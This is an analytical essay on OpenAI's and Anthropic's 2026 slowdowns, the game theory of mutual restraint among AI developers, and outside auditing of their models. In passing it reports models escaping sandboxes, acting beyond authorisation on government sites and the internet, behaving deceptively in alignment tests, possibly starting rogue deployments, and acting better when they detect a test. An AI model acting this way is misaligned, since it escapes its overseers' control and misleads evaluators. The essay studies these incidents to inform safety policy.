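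The four leaders agreed on a direction, but the day's only new safety commitment was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, which does not by itself slow AI development. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the campaign was an election-season trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

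### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI had already paused once. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing releases.

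OpenAI paused training again in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as the second halt in three months, after one in July, so Heath may have been describing the July halt or a separate one. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI develops. OpenAI later attributed the pause to a different incident, in which an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

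OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer for an improvement. OpenAI also lost any work on GPT-6.1 that it could not reuse.

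Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

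Anthropic also held back finished models. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to a model's release, but the six-week delay and the release pause were separate decisions.

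Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

| When | What the developer held back | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI's most advanced training | Resources moved to safety; no figure |
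| September 2026 | Training and testing of OpenAI's strongest models | "A real competitive cost", by its own account; no figure |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | About a month's wait for a better model |
| November 2026 to January 2027 or later | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks |
| Disclosed November 30, 2026 | General release of new Anthropic models, and full staff use of one | Some later launches; no figure |
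| Announced November 30, 2026 | Use of each new frontier model in Anthropic's capabilities research | Two weeks per model |

### How much time the delays bought

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates that postponing the pre-training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so it can keep improving its methods and start the run in January from a better position. It may therefore lose weeks of sales while delaying dangerous capabilities by only days. But Lifland's estimate does not cover other safety benefits. Anthropic says it wants the six weeks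 to make its weights harder to steal and its models better aligned, which could reduce the danger even if the next model arrived on the same date.

Lifland expects a larger effect from the 14-day wait. If it stayed in force throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one its chief executive recommends for the whole industry, which is roughly what one would expect from a company caught in an incentive effect.

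Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given anything up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training a batch of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Outsiders cannot yet determine whether Anthropic gave anything up, though embedded evaluators might be able to.

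### The other developers

Google DeepMind contributed Hassabis's endorsement. None of the four leaders was from Meta, although Meta and xAI signed that month's White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. At the end of November, Lotz mentioned training delays only at Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weak evidence that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI continued at full speed, because a company can postpone a training run without telling anyone.

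Berkowitz wrote in September that no one in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Condon reported that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed later that month to share information on AI dangers, but that Trump also told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones, which he estimates is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week slowdown would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size.

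It isn't clear whether any rival gained ground. OpenAI has not said how much progress it lost in its September pause, and Anthropic's six weeks are not over. The two companies also slowed down in the same few months, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, noted that OpenAI had already been forced to slow down by about as much as Anthropic was now proposing to. That may have reduced how much Anthropic stood to lose by pausing voluntarily.

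### What they asked of everyone else

On November 30, the day Anthropic disclosed its delay, both companies published proposals for the whole industry. Amodei's second essay on pacing outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a way to slow frontier development when safety falls behind. He would accept slowing it with a cap on computing power for AI research, but he prefers to block training or deployment until the matching safeguards exist, because that gives companies a reason to build them. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

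Lifland disagrees with him about pausing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes limits on how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improve, but would have to show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests tracking progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. According to Constantin, OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

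### Why they may have slowed down

Developers who slowed down out of duty to the public would do so before anything went wrong and keep waiting even when a rival gained. Anthropic's postponement is the best candidate for such a case. Amodei says no incident prompted it, and judging by his description of the race, the policy Anthropic adopted in February did not require a company with such a small lead to wait. Anthropic also gave up other work to use the time. It is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two companies' announcements.

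In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges Anthropic's record of accepting such costs to be mixed. The present delay will be tested in January, when Anthropic may have a clearer idea of what waiting costs. Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then.

Fear of accidents explains OpenAI's conduct better. Its pauses followed escapes by its own models, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in tests. A break-in at another company's systems makes a ruinous disaster seem more likely, so even a selfish firm has a reason to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Fear of accidents may also have influenced Anthropic, since Amodei urged every developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

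But an accident explains less about how other developers behaved. Johnson reports that models from Google and Meta also escaped their test environments over the summer, so fear of accidents alone should have led those companies to announce pauses too. Perhaps those escapes were milder. Altman called the Hugging Face incident the most severe that OpenAI had seen.

Fear of lawsuits is a related possible explanation, but there is less evidence for it. California didn't sue OpenAI over the break-in until November, after the pauses, although the company's lawyers could have anticipated a suit like it. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with safety laws. A chief executive who mainly feared lawsuits would more likely ask for protection from them.

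A less flattering explanation is that the companies wanted rules that would bind their rivals or keep harsher rules away. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation carried by EconoTimes, argues that a slowdown could put off Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. Costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could also stop smaller companies, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. The timing fits this explanation, since the September statements came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were demanding action on AI, and the November proposals came a few weeks before a new Congress. OpenAI's proposal has no first limit and no penalty, as might be expected if the company wanted credit for supporting limits without being held to one, or if it equally wanted to open a negotiation.

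However, OpenAI and Anthropic did hold models back before any law required it, so they at least partly met Sacks's challenge. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws than the federal government in most areas, which someone trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to want. Both companies asked for binding rules, but this doesn't settle their motives because, as Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, a company that sincerely feared the race would ask for them too. If the slowdown was mainly strategic, the voluntary delays should end once legislation becomes less likely or a rival begins to pull ahead.

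Finally, a shortage of computing power may have meant that companies give up less by pausing a training run, because they can use the same chips to serve paying customers. In September, OpenAI had so little computing power to spare that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reported. The shortage could have made its pause later that month easier, although nobody has shown that it did. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, since it had plenty of cash.

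The Conversation's article goes further and suggests that a safety pause could be an excuse for models that have stopped improving. That is hard to reconcile with METR's calculation that confidential data from Anthropic implied progress at almost twice the normal rate. A shortage of computing power is a more plausible explanation, and OpenAI's records could test it by showing whether most of the chips freed by the pause went to customers, as expected in a shortage, or whether some sat idle or went to safety research, as expected if the pause was about safety.

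## When rivals expect to meet again

Anthropic's postponement runs until at least January 2027. If OpenAI pulls ahead in the meantime, Anthropic can respond by hurrying its next model, and OpenAI knows this. Most of the race models described earlier leave out such responses, because the developers in them choose precautions only once. Rivals who expect to meet again can each make their precautions depend on what the other does, and this can keep even selfish companies careful without a law or a contract. Economists study this possibility with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly.

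### How a threat can sustain care

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or hasty in every period. If both are careful, each earns R, and if both are hasty, each earns P. If only one is hasty, it earns T and its careful rival earns S. Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

If two rivals meet only once, each earns more by being hasty, whatever the other does. Haste earns 5 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a hasty one. Both therefore choose haste and earn 1, although both could have earned 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

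Now suppose the two developers meet every period. Each stays careful until it discovers that the other has been hasty, then is hasty forever. This strategy is called a grim trigger. A developer that breaks the norm earns T in each of the k periods before its rival reacts, and P in every period after that. It values a dollar one period away at δ dollars today.

Staying careful is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

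Breaking the norm is worth

(1 − δ^k)T / (1 − δ) + δ^k P / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that care pays at least as well when

R ≥ (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P,

which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The left side is the weight the developer gives to the moment when retaliation begins. The right side is the developer's gain from cheating divided by its later loss when its profit falls from T to P. In the example, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.5 if the rival reacts after one period and at least 0.84 if it takes four.

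The contest may also end for good, perhaps because one developer wins. If the chance of this is 0.2 each period and δ is 0.9, the effective weight on the next period is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Developers keep taking care wherever the figure in the table is at least 0.5.

| Periods before the rival reacts | Weight if the contest never ends | Weight if it ends with probability 0.2 each period |
|---|---|---|
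| 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

A 20% chance that the rivals' interaction will end cuts the longest tolerable delay from six periods to two. Even with a two-period delay, care would fail if that chance rose to 22%.

Retaliation can deter cheating without lasting forever. With an effective weight of 0.72 and a rival that reacts after one period, cheating is unprofitable if both developers then rush for two periods. If the rival takes two periods to react, the retaliation has to last nine periods.

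When the norm concerns safety, a developer punishes a rival for rushing by rushing too, so carrying out the threat endangers the public. The threat also protects outsiders only if the developers themselves earn more when both are careful than when both rush. The same incentive helps companies keep prices high at their customers' expense.

There is some evidence that AI developers would prefer that they all take care, though it comes from statements that didn't commit the speakers to anything. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

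### What people do in the laboratory

Researchers reproduce this situation by having a computer decide at random, after each round, whether a pair plays another. The probability of another round serves as δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 such studies, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They used the data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with payoffs equivalent to T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

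| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| About 90% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Practised players respond strongly to the prospect of meeting again, while beginners barely respond. AI developers are in some ways beginners, because their executives have competed in business before but can't practise building advanced AI over and over.

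People also often fail to cooperate when a grim trigger could sustain cooperation. By the fifteenth game in the pooled data, 53% of people cooperated in the opening round when this condition held, against 17% when it did not. Dal Bó and Fréchette had already concluded in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that the condition is necessary for cooperation among experienced players, but these results show that it is far from sufficient.

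The payoff S helps to explain why. It does not appear in the condition because the derivation assumes that the rival starts out careful, but a real player has to consider what happens if the rival is hasty from the start. In one experiment, the payoffs were equivalent to the example's T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, but with S at −15. Very few people cooperated, even though the chance of another round was 75%, above the threshold of 50%.

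Economists call this doubt strategic uncertainty, and the example shows how much it can matter. Suppose a developer thinks its rival will either follow the grim trigger or always be hasty. With an effective weight of 0.72, care is the better choice only if the developer is confident enough that its rival is following the grim trigger:

| What a careful developer earns against a hasty rival | Confidence needed if haste shows after one period | Confidence needed if haste shows after two periods |
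|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 87% |
| −5 | 66% | 98% |

With a delay of two periods, taking care passes the grim-trigger test, but a developer would have to be nearly certain that its rival would cooperate before doing so itself. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only when trying to cooperate was not very risky.

More rivals make the problem worse. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty (2021)* studies repeated games in which everyone must cooperate for the group to succeed, so each player has to judge the chance that all the others will cooperate. If a developer has four rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to be careful, independently of the rest, the chance that all four are careful is 41%.

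In *Racing to Ruin*, trust matters in a similar way. Each firm suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with their next partner, usually a different person, if their last partner had opened by cooperating. If AI developers react the same way, one company's broken promise could make its rivals warier of companies that have kept theirs.

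### When the end is in sight

If both players know which round is the last, they do best by defecting in it, because nobody can retaliate afterward. They can foresee this in the round before, so the threat of retaliation has no force there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

People do not reason quite so strictly, but knowing when a game will end does affect how they play. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a meta-study by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), which found that cooperation always falls close to zero in a known last round. Games with a random ending show no similar collapse. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared the two kinds of game directly and found more cooperation when the ending was random, even though both lasted equally long on average. A later study of contributions to a public good found no such difference in average contributions.

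In another experiment, by Reuben and Suetens, participants could make different choices depending on whether the current round was the last. They cooperated less if it was, so much of their earlier cooperation was aimed at getting their partner to treat them well later.

A company that expects to go out of business is near its own last round, even if its industry will continue. This may partly explain why new garages in New York responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established garages did.

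### Repeating a choice without meeting the same person

The leprosy experiment, where people gave in more often over ten rounds than in a single choice, does not necessarily contradict these results. Its participants had ten chances to take the money, and nobody could reward or punish them later for what they chose. They either chose alone or traded with partners whom the experimenters changed at random, and the patient who lost the surgery could not respond.

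An experiment by Duffy and Ochs, which Dal Bó and Fréchette re-examine, isolates this difference. Everyone played a prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round. Cooperation rose slightly with experience when pairs stayed together. When the experimenters reshuffled anonymous partners after every round, in groups of six or fourteen, cooperation soon fell to about the level expected from people who meet only once.

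Reshuffling partners reduces cooperation less in a small group whose members know one another's records. Camera and Casari put people in groups of four and showed them how each member had acted. In the second round, 89% cooperated with a new partner who had cooperated with somebody else, compared with 62% when the new partner had defected. People reacted more strongly to how a partner had treated them, with 96% cooperating if the partner had cooperated with them and 40% if the partner had defected. The leading AI developers are few and know one another by name, so they resemble these groups more than the anonymous traders in Zurich.

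### Is AI development a repeated game?

The market for AI models looks like one in which rivals meet repeatedly. New models come out so often that a company that loses customers by delaying a release to finish its tests can try to win them back within months. Researchers move between companies, so a developer that breaks a norm may soon be trying to recruit people who watched it do so. Amodei's remark that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart also suggests that a single release seldom decides which company leads.

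However, more frequent releases strengthen restraint only if they help rivals discover breaches sooner. If the time between releases is halved, a developer puts more weight on the next one, but a breach that takes six months to discover goes unnoticed for twice as many releases.

The clause that lets OpenAI lower its safety requirements in response to a less careful rival resembles a threat of retaliation. OpenAI presents the clause as a way to adjust to a rival's conduct, not as a deterrent. It could still deter a rival that expected to lose its advantage if OpenAI lowered its requirements.

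The case against is that one developer might win permanently and then have no later round to fear. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument about the United States and China that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He expected any arms-control agreement to be extremely unstable in a tight race, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting.

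Leads also accumulate, which the simple game leaves out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that threaten to race forever if either stops keeping pace with safety research. New models stay hidden for a while before release, so a firm that races in secret can build a lead and keep it after its rival starts racing too. At intermediate levels of risk, the threat therefore works only if models stay hidden for less than some maximum time. If the risk is low enough, no threat can sustain restraint, while at high enough risk restraint can survive however long models stay hidden.

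In the worked example, suppose a lasting lead lets the cheat earn 2 instead of 1 after its rival retaliates. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 2/3, so with an effective weight of 0.72, care survives a delay of one period but not two. If the lead raises those earnings to 3 or more, the cheat does at least as well after retaliation as it would have by staying careful, and no amount of patience will sustain care.

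*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that combined repeated rounds with a final prize. The 338 participants played in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, while no single round earned a player more than 2.4. However, a winner who had often chosen unsafe development was more likely to lose everything.

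People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. Among people who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks than people who were ahead. Retaliation works by matching a rival's unsafe choice, but matching can also drive a race to the bottom, because the rival could respond with further carelessness.

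The experiment cannot show how much of this the prize caused, because every version had the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han also found these patterns only after their preregistered predictions had failed. Two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones, so players had less reason to keep playing safe together than they would in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

The danger may also be so great that a developer gains nothing by cheating, even in a single round. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares the race to a standoff in which each side would rather hold back unless it expects the other to strike. In the notation above, T is then below R, and two developers that trust each other will be careful even if they never meet again. What Hassabis and Amodei said about pausing fits this game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the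 Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which both sides sabotage each other, and then adds repeated play and decisive "wonder weapons".

Much of the disagreement is about whether a lead in AI makes it easier to pull further ahead. So far rivals have usually caught up, which favours the view that the game repeats. That record will become a poor guide if AI that speeds up AI research widens the gaps between the leading developers. Restraint could fail before then, because it depends on how long each developer expects the contest to last. Anthropic has disclosed that it had met its AI-research threshold, and executives who take this as a sign that the last round is near have less reason to fear retaliation, whether or not they are right.

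## Whether outsiders can see what developers do

The threat of retaliation restrains a developer only if somebody would notice that it had rushed. Observability is how quickly and reliably rivals or outsiders can see whether a developer is following a norm. If a developer has promised two months of testing, for example, an outsider checking that promise has to know what counts as a finished test and see the records. The outsider must also have no stake in the finding and publish it while others can still act on it.

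The check doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier two-developer example, suppose a rival has a fixed chance q of discovering haste in each period, and is hasty forever once it does. Care then pays if

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

If developers value the next period at 0.9 times the current one, an 11% chance of discovery per period is enough. If the contest also has a 20% chance of ending each period, the required chance of discovery rises to 39%.

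### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

The Indian state of Gujarat makes many of its factories hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally a plant picked and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

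Under the normal arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but according to the repeat readings, 59% did. So at least 52 of every 100 plants were over the limit despite a clean report. The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

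The researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell from the main comparison which change mattered most. The readings also went to a regulator that could close a plant, so honest reports had more effect than they would have had on their own.

### When firms improve the grade

Publishing a result can change what firms do without reducing the harm. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The study became a standard argument for disclosure.

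Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reassessed it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and new records of reported illnesses. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. When they ran the same analysis on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent drop in illness. The finding that scores rose still holds, but there is no longer evidence that grading reduced illness.

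Nursing homes are a clearer case of firms improving what outsiders measure. In 2002 the US government began to publish quality scores for them. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that homes improved on the published measures and got worse on others. But *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (Werner, Konetzka and Kruse, 2009) found that unpublished aspects of care improved overall, though they stayed the same or declined in homes with low scores. A struggling AI developer might likewise move staff from unpublished tests to the ones it has to publish.

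### What AI developers disclose

| Channel | What it shows | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Test results the developer selects | Anyone | Usually on release |
| Outside testing before release | Results on a limited set of tests | The evaluator, then readers of a summary | Usually on release |
| Access to internal models | Unreleased models and company data | The evaluator, then readers of an edited report | Weeks or months later |
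| Whistleblowers | What one employee knows | Managers, officials or the press | Unpredictable |
| California's SB 53 | The safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Anyone | On release; within 30 days for major changes to the framework |
| California's SB 53 | Serious incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | The state's emergency office | Within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger); about every three months |
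| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The safety framework; serious incidents | Anyone; state officials | On publication; within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | The framework, a report on each model, and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office; the public may get summaries | Around release; 2 to 15 days for incidents |

A system card is a document about a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but a long card can still be incomplete. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

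The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was defensible, but Anthropic's own threshold was a factor of two, and readers of the public version could not tell how close the company thought it was to that threshold.

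The new laws require disclosure but mostly let developers decide what to disclose. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that the California and New York laws and the European code all let companies write their own standards and check their own compliance. This is slightly unfair to the European code, which calls for signatories to bring in independent evaluators, though it allows exceptions and doesn't specify how much access the evaluators should get. Gallagher's stronger point is that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its legal compliance framework would probably pass the company, because the framework requires so little.

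### Testing before release

Some outside testing happens before a model goes on sale, but it is rushed. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It ran a few tests of its own and otherwise relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR was unpaid. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved it. An evaluator in this position could spot a contradiction in the company's evidence, but would have trouble finding something the company had left out.

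Government testers are more independent because they don't need a developer's money or goodwill to survive. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately turned on the internet connection, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. The institute made this episode public, whereas Anthropic had disclosed the three earlier break-ins by Claude models.

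### A look at four companies' internal models

Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but not one that would withstand serious efforts to stop it.

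The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on earlier agreements. But each could withdraw silently at any time before it cleared its private information for publication, so if a company had left because it disliked METR's findings, readers would not have known. METR was candid about the other compromises. It needs good relations with developers, so it set a high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor central. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That is tolerable in a study of risk across the industry, but customers and rivals need those comparisons if they want to punish the least careful developer.

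### What followed Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators

On September 18, six days after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would be one of them, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in the industry's reputation.

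Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) said that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Six METR employees got equipment and desks from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates.

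Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were still working under older terms when they published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR on October 20. They had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it asked for no redactions.

The first result of the deeper access came on November 5, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work began on August 12, a month before Amodei's public promise, and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, with about 15 interviews.

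METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore gives developers a legitimate reason to hide what outside checkers find, even though it also makes those checks more necessary.

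METR's position can be set beside the two arrangements in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, normal arrangement | Gujarat, new arrangement | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The plant | Chance | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Nobody at Anthropic, though it supplies free use of its models |
| Who repeats the work | Nobody, as a rule | Engineers, at random | Nobody, as a rule |
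| Who receives the findings | The regulator | The regulator | The public, after Anthropic's redactions |

Refusing payment removes an evaluator's most obvious reason to be lenient, and METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Still, a developer that dislikes one evaluator can invite a more lenient one next time. Assigning evaluators at random would prevent this, but it would require enough qualified evaluators and someone other than the developers to run the process.

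According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the six companies behind September's White House accord have now agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Their dates for control standards and board reviews are in January, so they are due to choose the auditors before they settle the standards.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra argues that evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Publishing it would also help rival developers, who learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents. And if evaluators have to show their evidence, a company gains less by hiring a friendly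 one.

### What stays out of sight

Judging the industry by its released models can be badly misleading. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed apart from one jump, but that argument fails once the internal models are included. California's law covers internal use only through summaries that go to the state's emergency office and are not shown to the public.

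Models may also detect a test and behave better during it, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. An evaluator can take this into account if a model's written reasoning mentions that it is probably being tested, but a model can also detect a test without writing that down. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, therefore argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter the activity inside a model. An evaluator with ten days of ordinary access can't do this, so even an honest and unhurried evaluation may report better behavior than the model would show outside the test.

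Employees can see much of what evaluators miss. SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to managers or the authorities, and requires the companies to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law protects only employees whose jobs involve managing catastrophic risk, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed skipped tests might not be protected. It also doesn't protect employees who go to the press. A written company policy may also give employees little protection. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but thought Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They found no clear reporting channel at Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

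### Norms that outsiders can check today

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, when it revised the text, and whether it released a system card with a new model. Customers and rivals can test a released model's safeguards by trying to get around them. The standards are clear and the evidence is public, so outsiders notice breaches of these norms within days.

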